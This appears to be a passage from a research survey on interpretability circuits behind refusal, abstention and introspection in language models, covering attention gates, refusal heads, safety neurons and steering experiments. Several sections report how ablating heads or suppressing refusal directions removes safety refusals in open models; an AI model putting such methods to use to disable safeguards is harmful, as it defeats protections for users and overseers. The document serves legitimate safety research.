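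The method explains attention scores better than it explains attention itself, because the share a position receives also depends on the scores of all the others. Researchers still have to look for important inhibitory effects by hand. Backup heads also complicate the tests. In an experiment on a repeated name, the researchers had to alter roughly 3 to 10 percent of the heads to change the response, but fewer than half as many when they froze the other heads' attention patterns.

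### A refusal feature that redirects attention

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied a case in which attention links recognised harm to a changed response. They gave Haiku 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement of harmful intent before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent, about what guessing would achieve. A model that always withheld the correct answer would score close to zero.

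The model's assessment of the facts was mostly intact. In 93 percent of cases, the "correct answer" feature was still more active on the correct option than on the wrong one. But the heads that normally select the correct option no longer attended to it reliably. This rules out a later step swapping the answer after the heads have selected the correct option.

The researchers traced the interference to one "refuse and redirect" feature, which is usually active when the assistant detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. In the answer-selecting heads, this feature hardly interacts with "correct answer" features, but it does interact with features for harmful phrases, which lowers the attention score. This interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features.

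An invented example shows how this can change the answer. Suppose the "correct answer" features give the correct option a score of 2.0 and the wrong one a score of 1.0, so that the correct option gets 73 percent of the attention. "Refuse and redirect" then becomes active at 2.0, and its weight with the harm feature is −0.5. If the harm feature is active at 2.0 on the correct option and at 0.5 on the wrong one, the scores become

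correct option: 2.0 + 2.0 × 2.0 × (−0.5) = 0

wrong option: 1.0 + 2.0 × 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.5

The wrong option now gets 62 percent of the attention, although the "correct answer" features have not changed.

Turning down the "refuse and redirect" action feature brought Haiku's accuracy back to 93 percent, recovering most of what it had lost. The researchers got the same result when they changed only the feature's effect on the queries of some middle-layer heads. Most of the feature's influence on the answer therefore passes through these heads, so the link from the feature to the response is short.

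How the model recognises harm at the start of the chain is less clear. Removing the harm signal from the correct option would restore the right answer in the invented example, but it did not do so consistently in Haiku. Adding the signal to the wrong option raised accuracy to 81 percent, but only with changes to more layers, beginning earlier in the model. Recognition of harm may be spread over several features and layers before it activates "refuse and redirect". Goel and colleagues ask readers to treat these results as preliminary. They do not give exact layers, and it is unknown how many steps lead to the "refuse and redirect" feature.

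### Recognition in models with different responses

In two 2026 studies, Frank looks for a similar connection in open models, mostly using questions that are politically sensitive in China. The first, *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026), is the source of the earlier comparison of four models that recognised sensitive questions but answered them differently. Human reviewers labelled 128 answers to questions in Chinese and could give each answer more than one label. They found propaganda in 94 percent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 78 percent of those from DeepSeek-R1. They rated 88 percent of GLM-4-9B's answers as accurate and 59 percent of those from Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, as evasive.

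Frank trained the classifiers, or probes, on 48 questions, and they reached 100 percent training accuracy at every layer he examined. He then ran a null-probe control, training probes to distinguish food from technology, which should have nothing to do with censorship. These probes also reached 100 percent. Probes trained on randomly shuffled labels did too, in Qwen3-8B from layer 3 onwards. The activations have 4,096 dimensions, so a classifier can separate 48 examples into almost any two groups. Perfect accuracy on the training questions is therefore no evidence that a model represents political sensitivity.

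In a better test, Frank trained each probe on five topics, such as Tibet and Hong Kong, and tested it on a sixth. Accuracy on the held-out topics averaged between 93.8 and 100 percent in eight models. These figures come from each model's best layer, which Frank chose after seeing the results. Averaged over a fixed band of middle layers, accuracy was only 78.8 percent for GLM-4-9B and 83.3 percent for Phi-4-mini, but still well above chance. In a similar test on held-out questions, probes with shuffled labels scored about 50 percent, which is chance.

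To test whether the models use this information, Frank suppressed the political-sensitivity direction in four of them. In Qwen3-8B, 39 percent of the answers then described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. The direction seems to encode facts about the topic as well as its sensitivity, as expected of a semantic feature. In the other three models, evasive answers fell only from six to four out of 32. The first study does not identify the components that connect recognition to the response.

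### A gate head and its amplifiers

In his second study, Frank searched for these components among the attention heads. For Qwen3-8B, he used 120 pairs of political questions. One pair asked what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989 and what happened at the Berlin Wall that year. He applied four tests.

- **Output attribution** measures how strongly each head pushes directly towards refusal words and away from the first word of the normal answer. Head 17 in layer 17, or L17.H17, ranked only 292nd among 1,152 heads.
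- **Directional intervention** weakens the sensitivity direction inside one head and measures how much more likely the answer to the harmless question becomes. On an initial set of 24 pairs, L22.H7 came first and L17.H17 sixth.
- **Activation interchange** swaps one head's activation between the two questions of a pair. Among the ten best heads from the previous test, L17.H17 had the strongest combined effect in both directions.
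- **Knockout** removes L17.H17 and measures how much later heads contribute to refusal. Five of the six heads that Frank checked contributed less.

Frank concludes that attention head L17.H17 is a gate that triggers amplifier heads in later layers. In this 36-layer model, the signal for political sensitivity forms at layers 15 and 16 (42 to 44 percent of the model's depth). The gate follows at layer 17 (47 percent), and the main amplifiers are in layers 22 and 23 (61 to 64 percent). On sensitive questions, the gate attends mainly to the sensitive word. The amplifiers attend mostly to formatting and position tokens, so they probably strengthen the existing signal rather than read the topic again.

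The interchange test provides the evidence that the gate comes first. Frank takes the model's answer to the harmless question and measures its loss, which is higher the less likely the model finds that answer. He then computes

gap = loss after the sensitive question − loss after the harmless question

necessity = reduction in loss after the sensitive question when the head gets its harmless activation / gap

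sufficiency = increase in loss after the harmless question when the head gets its sensitive activation / gap

L17.H17 had a necessity of 1.13 percent and a sufficiency of 0.34 percent. If the gap were 1.00, swapping the head's activation would change the loss by 0.011 in one direction and 0.003 in the other. The effect is small, but it is unlikely to be due to chance, since none of 10,000 random reassignments of signs matched it.

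The gap is also hard to interpret because part of it comes from the change of subject. Even a model without any censorship would be unlikely to respond to a question about Tiananmen Square with an answer about the Berlin Wall, so a head that merely copied the name of the place could pass the interchange test. The percentages could understate the gate's share of the response policy for the same reason. Automated judges counted refusals for only nine of the 120 sensitive questions, eight of them about Tiananmen, although they probably missed some. For Qwen3-8B, the gap mostly reflects differences other than outright refusal.

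This problem affects the knockout test less because the test measures a push towards refusal words. Frank compared the effect of removing the gate, L17.H17, with that of removing ten random heads at similar depths on 20 pairs. Removing the gate reduced later heads' contributions by an average of 10.5 percent, compared with 3.9 percent for the random heads and 7.7 percent for the strongest of them. Later heads therefore depend on the gate more than on an ordinary head, but they keep most of their contribution without it.

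Frank repeated the four tests on Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B. Some layer counts differ between his two papers, so the depths below assume 36, 32 and 26 layers.

| Model | Gate | Depth | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | L17.H17 | 47% | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | L13.H7 | 41% | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | L13.H2 | 50% | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

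The order is similar in all three models, but in each of them one later head contributed more to refusal after the knockout. In Phi-4-mini, this was L16.H13, which Frank describes as the model's top amplifier. Either the head compensates for the missing gate, or it does not depend on the gate in the way the name "amplifier" suggests.

Frank also screened nine larger or older models but did not run the knockout test on them. The best candidate in each model had a necessity between 1.0 and 4.7 percent. In Qwen2.5-72B, the best candidate was 99 percent of the way through the model, with hardly any later layers left to trigger. Frank therefore does not claim that these models have the same circuit.

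### What removing the gate changes

These measurements all concern internal signals or the probability of a given answer. Frank tested whether the gate affects the generated text by removing the contributions of selected heads in Phi-4-mini and giving the model harmful requests. In a first test with automated scoring, the model refused 30 of 30 requests both before and after he removed the gate. After he removed a group of 26 heads from several layers, it refused 18. A similar intervention in Gemma-2-2B reduced refusals only from 30 to 29.

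Two people then scored a further set of responses from Phi-4-mini without knowing which heads Frank had removed, and a third settled their four disagreements. The model refused 33 of 33 requests without intervention and 32 of 33 without the gate. Removing either of two groups of heads within a single layer left 30 refusals, while removing ten heads spread over several layers left eight. For 15 requests, the scorers had seen responses both with and without these ten heads. Removing the heads changed 11 of these responses from a refusal to another response, and changed none in the opposite direction.

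With only 33 responses per condition, removing the gate could still reduce refusals by as much as 15 percentage points. Frank also chose the subset for human scoring after generating the responses, though without looking at the text or the scores. These limitations cast little doubt on the difference between removing one head and removing ten across layers. Removing the group of 26 heads had a smaller effect than removing the group of ten, leaving 14 refusals, so which heads are removed matters more than how many. Some heads work against refusal, and removing them too might explain the smaller effect.

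An attention head may be able to trigger a refusal even if the model can refuse without it. Frank disguised 120 harmful requests so that Phi-4-mini refused none of them, then replaced the activation of head L13.H7 with its activation on the plain version of each request. An automated scorer counted 58 refusals. This is the best evidence for a gate in Phi-4-mini, but no human checked the scorer's labels. The same experiment on political questions produced no refusals in Qwen3-8B, even when the activations of ten heads were replaced. That test is weak, however, because the scorer found only nine refusals of the plain questions.

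"Gate" suggests a component that can stop what comes after it, and none of Frank's three main candidates has been shown to do that. L13.H7 may be one of several possible triggers for refusal in Phi-4-mini. "Early contributor" would be a safer description of L17.H17, because Frank did not test whether removing it changes the text Qwen3-8B generates.

Changing the sensitivity signal had much larger effects than changing one head. As Frank weakened the signal in Qwen3-8B's residual stream, the model went from refusing all eight questions about Tiananmen to refusing none. Strengthening it enough on the matched harmless questions produced refusals for some topics but not others. These results, also scored automatically, suggest that recognition controls the response, but through more than one head.

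### Detection heads, refusal heads and safety neurons

Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, study groups of components from the start. They use 51 pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "bomb" in one and "model" in the other, and distinguish three kinds of component in six open models.

- **Harmful detection heads** attend more strongly from the last token of the prompt to the changed word when that word is harmful.
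- **Refusal heads** write along the refusal direction while the model generates its response. The researchers compute this direction from the difference between responses to harmful and harmless prompts.
- **Safety neurons** write along the same direction but belong to feed-forward blocks.

To test the link between the two kinds of head, they swapped only the detection heads' outputs between the prompts of each pair and measured how much of the difference in the refusal heads' contribution this explained. In five models, giving the harmful prompt the outputs from the harmless one removed 19.5 to 34.6 percent of the difference. The reverse swap produced 39.4 to 70.6 percent of it. In Llama 3 8B, the figures were only 0.7 and 18.2 percent.

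These effects cannot be compared with the much smaller effects of Frank's gates, because Chu and colleagues exchange many heads at once and measure the effect on other heads, whereas Frank exchanges one head and measures the effect on the probability of an answer. The comparison between adding and removing the harmful signal is more informative. Adding it had a larger effect, as one would expect if refusal heads receive similar signals by several routes.

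The detection heads respond more strongly to harmful requests than to prompts that are merely alarming or difficult. In the three models the researchers checked, the heads' push towards refusal was about three to four times as strong for harmful requests as for harmless ones designed to look harmful. It was weaker still for hard mathematics problems.

The role of the safety neurons is less certain. Removing them weakened the refusal heads more than removing the detection heads did. Chu and colleagues conclude that the neurons pass the signal from detection heads to refusal heads. To confirm this, the researchers would have to change the detection heads while holding the neurons at their original values. The definition of refusal heads is also broad. Because it averages over the whole response, it can include heads that help phrase a refusal after it has begun.

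Strengthening selected components raised the average share of safe responses to adversarial prompts from 43.2 to 69.7 percent. Five of the six models also became more likely to refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, so the effect was not limited to requests correctly recognised as harmful.

Other papers use similar names for different components. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) uses "refusal heads" for heads that attend strongly to an empty reasoning section before the response, and finds the most influential ones in the lower layers. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) uses "refusal suppression heads" for a small fraction of heads in reasoning models whose outputs work against refusal. Two papers that both report refusal heads may therefore have found different mechanisms.

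### One link or a cascade

Attention heads are only part of the path from recognising to refusing. In Qwen3-8B, Frank found that feed-forward blocks supply about 23 percent of the direct push towards refusal on varied political questions and about 61 percent on questions about a single topic. By one of his internal measures, the most important feed-forward layers had larger effects than the gate.

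Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared the two kinds of block in 18 pairs of models before and after chat training. At each layer, they measured how easily a probe could recognise harmful requests from a block's output. They also measured how far that output raised the score

log Σ exp(support for refusal words) − log Σ exp(support for compliant words)

Recognition was easier from the outputs of attention blocks in all 36 models, especially in the early layers. In the chat-trained models, feed-forward blocks raised the refusal score more on harmful requests than on harmless ones, mainly near the end of the network. The final quarter of the layers supplied a median of 64 percent of this positive contribution, compared with 23 percent before chat training.

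The researchers then changed the outputs of early attention blocks, which shifted the final refusal score. Restoring the later feed-forward outputs to their original values removed much more of this shift than restoring the later attention outputs did. Much of the influence of early attention therefore passes through later feed-forward blocks rather than directly from an attention head to the refusal words.

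Many blocks also contribute to the refusal direction itself. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of blocks through which they could reproduce the effect of changing this direction in four models. The sets they found contained 28 to 48 percent of the blocks before the chosen layer and reproduced 88 to 101 percent of the effect. They call this sparse because more than half of the blocks are unnecessary. It is still far more than one link, although their search method does not guarantee the smallest possible set. Attention supplied most of the difference between harmful and harmless requests, while some feed-forward blocks worked against the refusal direction.

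The two studies measure different parts of the model, so they need not conflict. Siu and colleagues examine how the refusal direction forms before a chosen layer, and Weng and colleagues find the strongest push towards refusal words near the end of the model. Together with Frank's and Chu's experiments, these results suggest a cascade in which early attention gathers evidence of harm, a refusal signal builds up over many blocks, and late feed-forward blocks turn it into words. The cascade could still have few successive steps, because many components can do the same work in parallel. Frank's account of Qwen3-8B has two known steps between the sensitivity signal and the output, the gate and the amplifiers, but nobody has broken the feed-forward part down into features.

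The last part of the cascade seems to run only when the answer begins. In six Qwen models that write out their reasoning before they answer, Weng and colleagues could detect harmfulness throughout the reasoning. The feed-forward contribution to the refusal score stayed weak until just before the first word of the answer, when it jumped to a median of 16.8. This would fit a gate that requires both recognised harm and the start of an answer. However, the score only measures support for refusal words as the next token, and such words are unlikely during the reasoning whatever the model eventually answers.

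## Default answers that recognition switches off

In release from inhibition, recognition switches off a response that is active by default, whereas when a model refuses a dangerous request, recognising harm switches the refusal on. Researchers have reported release from inhibition for questions about people and things, and for questions about whether someone has tampered with the model's activations.

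Attribution graphs omit inactive features, so researchers have to start from the suppressed default feature and look for what switched it off. They also have to rule out the possibility that recognition directly promotes the alternative response. If recognition works by removing a default, suppressing the default feature should change the response even when the model recognises nothing, and features that directly promote the alternative should matter much less.

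### Known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that track whether a model knows anything about a person or thing. They gave Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters unfinished sentences about basketball players, films, cities and songs, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. The researchers dropped the cases in between. At the last token of each name, they then computed for every SAE feature

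separation score = share of known names that activate the feature − share of unknown names that activate it

and the reverse for features that respond to unknown names. In Gemma-2-2B, the scores peaked around layer 9 of 26, or 35 percent of the way through the model.

The best features distinguished known names from unknown ones for all four kinds. One was active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on the altered names "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Each pair is worded almost identically, so the features are unlikely to be responding only to the type of name. On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the features for unknown names were active more often and those for known names less often, as expected.

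The researchers then steered the chat version of Gemma-2-2B while it answered 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline to answer almost every time. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, although in one case it led the model to invent a birth date for Wilson Brown, a made-up player. Removing the unknown-name direction from everything the model writes to the residual stream made refusals much rarer. Results in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B were similar but weaker.

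This asymmetry suggests that unfamiliarity actively promotes refusal in Gemma. If a familiar name simply switched off a default refusal, strengthening the known-name feature should have had a large effect. The unknown-name feature might itself be a default that familiar names suppress, but Ferrando and colleagues did not trace a link between the two features. Their steering vectors were also large, about twice as long as the residual stream itself.

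The SAEs were trained on the base model, yet their features changed the chat model's refusals. Chat training therefore seems to have connected recognition that the base model already had to a new response. Anthropic's researchers suggested something similar for harm features in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The two features also affect how the model retrieves facts. In Gemma-2-2B, early attention heads combine the parts of a name at its last token, and later heads copy facts from there to the end of the prompt. Two of these later heads, in layers 18 and 20 (69 and 77 percent of the depth), attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-name feature reduced these two heads' attention to names, even known ones, and steering with the known-name feature increased it.

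The unknown-name feature may therefore cause a refusal in one of two ways. It may activate a refusal signal, or it may stop the heads from fetching the fact, leaving the model without an answer. Researchers could distinguish between these by repeating the steering while holding the heads' attention at its original values. Until then, the number of steps between an unfamiliar name and a refusal in Gemma is unknown.

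### The "can't answer" default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku traced more of the path. The researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays. Haiku did not recognise the name and apologised that it could not find a record of him, even though its features for sports made it more likely to name a sport. When Haiku was continuing a plain sentence about Batkin instead of answering as an assistant, it completed it with "pickleball".

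When the model responds as the assistant, a group of "can't answer" features outweighs its tendency to name a sport. Features that respond to almost any conversation between a human and an assistant directly activate this group, which suggests that it is active by default. Features for unfamiliar names activate it further. These may also be active by default, because the name's tokens and a general feature for first names are enough to activate them.

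When the same question was about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features were inactive or much weaker. The researchers traced the inputs to these features and found that features for known entities and known answers inhibited them. The inhibiting features received their input from features about Jordan, so there is one known intermediate step between recognising Jordan and switching off the default.

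Two interventions on the known-answer features gave the expected results. Activating them in the question about Batkin made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing them in the question about Jordan sometimes made it reply with words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make it decline to answer about Jordan.

That failure is compatible with the circuit. In the earlier invented example, a familiar name lowers the "can't answer" feature's total from 1.2 to −0.8. If the unfamiliar-name features added 0.5, the total would be −0.3 and the default would stay off. The failure could also mean that these features have little effect in Haiku.

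A misfire can produce a false answer by the same arithmetic. Any activation of the familiar-name feature above 2.4 switches the default off, so a name at 2.5 has the same effect as one at 4.0. Haiku made a mistake of this kind when the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. It named a famous paper in that field that he did not write. Several known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them substantially, the "can't answer" features became more active and Haiku eventually declined.

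When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, Haiku replied that it could not confidently name one. None of the known-answer features were active, and activating them made it name a made-up paper. In both cases, the gate depended on how familiar the name was, but a correct answer would have required a particular fact about the person. Recognising a name and recalling a paper appear to be separate computations, and their results can conflict.

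A small replication in English and Arabic, using the base version of Gemma-2-2B, adds little evidence about the gate. Its author added 4,697 features that were active for Jordan but not for Batkin to the prompt about Batkin. At twice their normal activation, they raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4 to 12.5 percent. In Arabic, the method worked at normal activation but failed at twice that. Removing the same features from the prompt about Jordan did about as much damage as removing an equal number of random features. The features probably represent facts about basketball as well as recognition of the name, and a base model has no default refusal to switch off.

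### Models that answer by default

Refusal is not the default in every model. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. The questions covered well-known facts, obscure facts, and events after the model's training data ended. The model answered 235 questions correctly and 402 incorrectly, and declined to answer the other 147. The same model labelled the answers, but a second model gave identical labels in a sample of 30.

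All 147 of Qwen3-1.7B's refusals were on questions about recent events. It answered all 153 questions about obscure older facts, 102 of them incorrectly. If the model refused by default unless it recognized the topic, it should have refused at least some of those questions. It seems instead to answer by default and to refuse only when something like a recent date triggers a refusal.

Kazei then computed the direction that best separates activations preceding refusals from those preceding wrong answers, and added it to the activation at the last prompt token, after the last of the model's 28 layers. When the added vector was almost as long as the activation itself, 97 percent of 30 responses that had been wrong opened like a refusal, up from 10 percent. Only 30 percent became actual refusals, and the others that opened this way went on to answer. Inserting the opening words into the response,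 without editing any activations, produced about the same share of refusals.

Pushing in the opposite direction turned 77 percent of the refusals into wrong answers but left 93 percent of the correct answers correct. The direction therefore controls how a response begins and has little effect on whether the model knows the fact.

Kazei used an SAE with 32,768 features to see what the direction consists of. Feature 2191 promotes the word "As", which opens the model's stock phrase "As of my knowledge cutoff". It was active on every refusal and on 49 percent of the wrong answers. Adding this feature's direction made a refusal opening the most likely first token for all 30 wrong answers tested. An apology feature was active on 97 percent of the refusals, but adding its direction never produced an apology, so a feature can be reliably active during a response without causing its opening words.

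Feature 2191 is a clear action feature, but only for the first word, and only about a third of the resulting responses become refusals. It lies at the very end of the network, and Kazei did not trace what activates it, so the layer where the chain starts and the number of steps before this feature are unknown.

Kazei searched the same dictionary for a feature that marks wrong answers and found none. The strongest candidates tracked topics, phrasing or the format of an answer. On this account, the normal route to answering produces a wrong answer when a fact is missing, so no gate has to misfire. The negative result is weak by itself, because the SAE came from the base model and captured only about half of the variation in the activations. In an older Gemma chat model, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature for undisclosed or unexplained matters that partly separated wrong answers from correct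 ones. As a classifier, it scored 73.2, where guessing scores 50 and perfect separation scores 100. The feature was in layer 13 of 18, and the model still gave the wrong answers.

The default probably depends on training after the base stage. Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B answered almost the same share of Kazei's questions correctly. But when the models did not correctly answer a question about a recent event, Llama declined 97.5 percent of the time and Qwen only about a third. Llama 3's developers included a stage that trained the model to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, and Kazei found no description of such a stage for Qwen3. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

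Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their questions included some with no definite answer and some about passages that lacked the necessary information. Just before the first token of the response, they computed

margin = support for the strongest answering token − support for the strongest abstaining token

A positive margin means the model favors answering. The margin's sign matched what the model then did in 97.6 percent of cases. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, but it was still positive for 27 percent of them.

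The researchers then trained adjustable gates on all attention heads and feed-forward blocks together to find which ones affect the margin. The resulting circuits contained a median of 5.2 percent of these components. Components that promote answering tended to be in earlier layers, while those that promote abstention came later and were often too weak to reverse the preference. Strengthening the answering components tenfold almost eliminated wrong abstentions, but strengthening the abstention components a thousandfold hardly reduced the number of unsupported answers.

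This contradicts the Haiku circuit less than it seems to. A signal can arrive late and still be active by default, so the order of the layers doesn't show which response is the default. The labels are also indirect, because the procedure calls a component abstention-promoting if it adds more to the margin on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. Such a component may push towards abstention mostly when the model could have answered, which might explain why strengthening it did not help. Still, given the circuit's size, a single "can't answer" gate is unlikely to control abstention in all of these models.

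### Noticing an injected concept

Models can also have a default answer to questions about their own internal states. In 2025, an Anthropic researcher added activation patterns for concepts such as "bread" to Claude models and asked whether they detected an injected thought. They sometimes did. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes the circuit behind this ability in Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers. The pattern for each concept is

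concept vector = activation for "Tell me about" the concept − average activation for 100 unrelated words

The researchers multiplied this vector by four and added it to the residual stream at layer 37, 60 percent of the way through the model. In the prompt, they told the model that half of the trials would contain an injected thought and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. Another language model judged the responses.

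Gemma reported the injection in 38.2 percent of trials on average across 500 concepts, and it never reported one in a control trial. Detection rates ranged from 100 percent for garlic to zero for silk, mirrors and irony. The absence of false reports holds only for the trial numbers used, 1 to 10. When the prompt called the test "Trial 30", the model reliably but falsely reported detecting apples.

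The base version of Gemma could not do the task. It reported an injection in about 40 percent of trials that had one and 42.3 percent of trials that did not. To find out when the ability appears during training, the researchers tested OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model with published snapshots from several training stages. After supervised finetuning, which trains a model to imitate good responses, the rate of correct reports minus the rate of false ones was −11.5 percentage points. The difference first became positive, at +9.8, after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make a preferred response more likely relative to a rejected one.

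The comparison between good and bad responses seems to matter more than the content of the training data. Training the supervised snapshot further on 5,000 preference pairs gave a difference of +14.4 points. Training on the preferred responses alone gave −13.5, and randomly swapping which response was preferred gave +0.6. Pairs from any single subject, including mathematics, worked to some extent. The same training on Gemma's base model reached +4.6 at best, far below the official chat model's +38.2, so preference training may be only part of the explanation for Gemma.

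### Evidence carriers and gates

To find the source of the default answer, the researchers used transcoders and selected the 200 features that push most strongly towards "No" and away from "Yes". They call these features gates. The most important gate, in layer 45, is active in ordinary text just before an emphatic "no". In the injection task, it is most active when nothing is injected and becomes less active as the injected vector grows, whether the vector points in its usual direction or the opposite one. This pattern is much weaker in the base model.

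The researchers then looked for earlier features that become more active as the injection gets stronger and whose output works against the gates. They found hundreds of thousands of these features, which they call evidence carriers. Some respond to a topic, such as geology when the injected concept is granite. Others respond to interjections or changes of subject in informal text.

In these experiments, ablation resets a feature to the value it has without an injection, so ablating the gates switches the default "No" back on. Patching does the reverse by setting features in a trial without an injection to their values from a trial with one. The naming test starts the response with a claim of detection and checks whether the model can name the concept.

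| | Gates | Evidence carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Location | layers 45–61 (73–98% of depth) | most common at layer 38 (61%) |
| Number ablated | fewer than 200 | 441,000 |
| Detection after ablation | 39.5% → 10.1% | 38.6% → 13.8% |
| Highest detection after patching | 25.1% | about 10.5% |
| Correct naming after ablation | 57.7% → 46.2% | 57.7% → 38.3% |

Fewer than 200 gates account for about three quarters of the detections. Suppressing them without an injection produces a report in at most a quarter of trials, so they are not the whole mechanism. The 200 features that push most strongly towards "Yes" had no meaningful effect in either test. This is good evidence for release from inhibition, because a circuit that worked by exciting "Yes" should have depended on those features.

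To test the link between the two groups, the researchers ablated all the carriers that act on the top gate. The gate's activation roughly doubled, both for trees, which Gemma detects 97 percent of the time, and for monuments, which it never detects. The gate is suppressed less for concepts that the model usually misses, so the model may miss some of them because the carriers don't suppress the gate enough.

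Attention seems to matter less than the feed-forward blocks. No single attention head was important, and removing whole attention layers had little effect. Replacing the output of the feed-forward block at layer 45 with its average from runs without an injection reduced detection from 39.0 to 24.2 percent, the largest drop for any block.

### Two stages without a one-feature link

Gemma's circuit is short, with two known stages in which carriers directly suppress gates, but no single feature controls the answer. Suppose a gate receives a constant input of 2.0 and 1,000 carriers each subtract 0.003, bringing the total to −1.0. Removing ten carriers raises the total only to −0.97, so the gate stays off. Removing 400 raises it to 0.2, and the default "No" returns. Ablating features one at a time would therefore reveal no cause, even though the carriers together control the gate.

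The carriers also respond to many different directions. If detection depended only on how far the vector extended along one direction, reversing the vector would always prevent it. The researchers tested this by injecting the difference between two concepts, once in each direction. Both directions led to a report in 23.3 percent of 1,000 pairs of concepts that Gemma usually detects, and in 3.2 percent of pairs of concepts it usually misses.

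Two opposing carriers are enough to explain how a gate can respond this way. If z is the amount of injection along one axis, the gate could compute

gate = ReLU(2.0 − 0.5 × ReLU(z) − 0.5 × ReLU(−z))

With no injection, the gate's value is 2.0. It falls to zero at both z = 4 and z = −4 because a different carrier responds to each sign. The model would need many such carriers to cover many unrelated axes, which fits the large number the researchers found.

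Another experiment split each concept vector into two parts: its component along the direction that best distinguished detected from missed concepts on average, and the remainder. Replacing a detected concept's component with that of a missed one lowered detection from 66.1 to 39.0 percent. Replacing only the remainder lowered it to 44.4 percent, so both parts affect detection. The direction alone explained 31 percent of the variation in detection rates between concepts, while 4,500 transcoder features explained 62 percent.

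The count of two stages depends partly on how features are grouped. The researchers also drew attribution graphs for the concept "bread", including one made after they had added a vector trained to improve detection. In that graph, a path ran from a food feature at layer 37, through features at layers 39 and 41 and several others, to a feature at layer 60 that usually precedes a "yes". The trained vector had already weakened the main gate, so this may not be the normal route, but it shows that some signals pass through more than two features.

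The "No" also has a source besides the gates. With a weaker injection, suppressing the model's refusal direction raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and false reports from zero to 7.3 percent, while the main gate behaved as before. Chat models often learn to deny having thoughts or internal states, and this seems to hide some detections independently of the gates.

### What the model detects

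It is unclear how much this ability depends on the meaning of the injected concept. According to *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), models notice that something is unusual but do not detect what it is. Their wrong guesses, often "apple", were unrelated in meaning to the injected concept. Models named the concept correctly much less often when the injection stopped before they began their response. Correct guesses may therefore occur mainly because the injected vector makes the model more likely to talk about the concept.

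The circuit in Gemma partly supports this. Detection worked best when the researchers injected the concept in the middle layers, while naming improved towards the late layers, which suggests largely separate mechanisms. But some carriers are specific to a topic, and ablating the carriers also made naming worse, so they seem to hold some information about the concept even if the gates only detect that something is wrong.

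*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that detection can be accurate but questions whether the model represents its own state. The model might just be sensitive to irregular activations and report them. The circuit is compatible with both interpretations, because each would require carriers that suppress a default "No".

The injection task is an unusual example for the claim about short circuits because the signal that switches off the default answer does not come from the text. Results with the trained vector are another reason not to generalise from this task. The vector raised detection of injected concepts by 75 percentage points without adding false reports. But when the researchers put words into the model's side of the conversation and asked whether it had written them, the same vector reduced the rate at which it recognised text that was not its own from 36.3 to 16.1 percent.

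## Choosing among actions by a condition

In the refusal and "can't answer" circuits, recognition switches one particular response on or off, but many instructions require the model to evaluate a condition and select the response that the prompt attaches to the result. For example, a customer-service prompt might tell the model to send messages that mention a refund to billing and all others to support. If the part of the model that makes this selection is reusable, it should still work when the prompt replaces "billing" and "support" with other responses.

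### One rule and four prompts

In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) looked for these two parts with the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". Each prompt contains the rule, eight worked examples and a new number, and the model completes the answer. A correct answer does not show whether the model first tested the condition and then looked up the word, or went straight from the number to the word.

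The researchers used activation patching to distinguish these possibilities. They copied the residual stream at the last token of a donor prompt into the run on a base prompt, one layer at a time. The later layers still had access to the rule in the base prompt, because its tokens come earlier and the copy did not affect them. The table uses 7 and 3 as example numbers.

| Prompt | Rule | Number | Condition | Prompt's own answer | Base run's answer if the copy carries the truth value | Base run's answer if the copy carries the answer word |
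|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | above 5: dog, otherwise cat | 7 | true | dog | – | – |
| Outcome donor | above 5: dog, otherwise cat | 3 | false | cat | cat | cat |
| Mapping donor | above 5: cat, otherwise dog | 7 | true | cat | dog | cat |
| Double donor | above 5: cat, otherwise dog | 3 | false | dog | cat | dog |

The mapping donor and the double donor show whether a vector represents the condition or the answer. If the vector from the mapping donor represents "true", the rule in the base prompt turns it into "dog" and the output doesn't change. If it represents "cat", the model outputs "cat". With the double donor, the output changes if the vector represents the condition and stays the same if it represents the answer. The outcome donor changes the output in both cases, so it shows where the effect of the number has arrived but not whether the vector there represents the condition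 or the answer.

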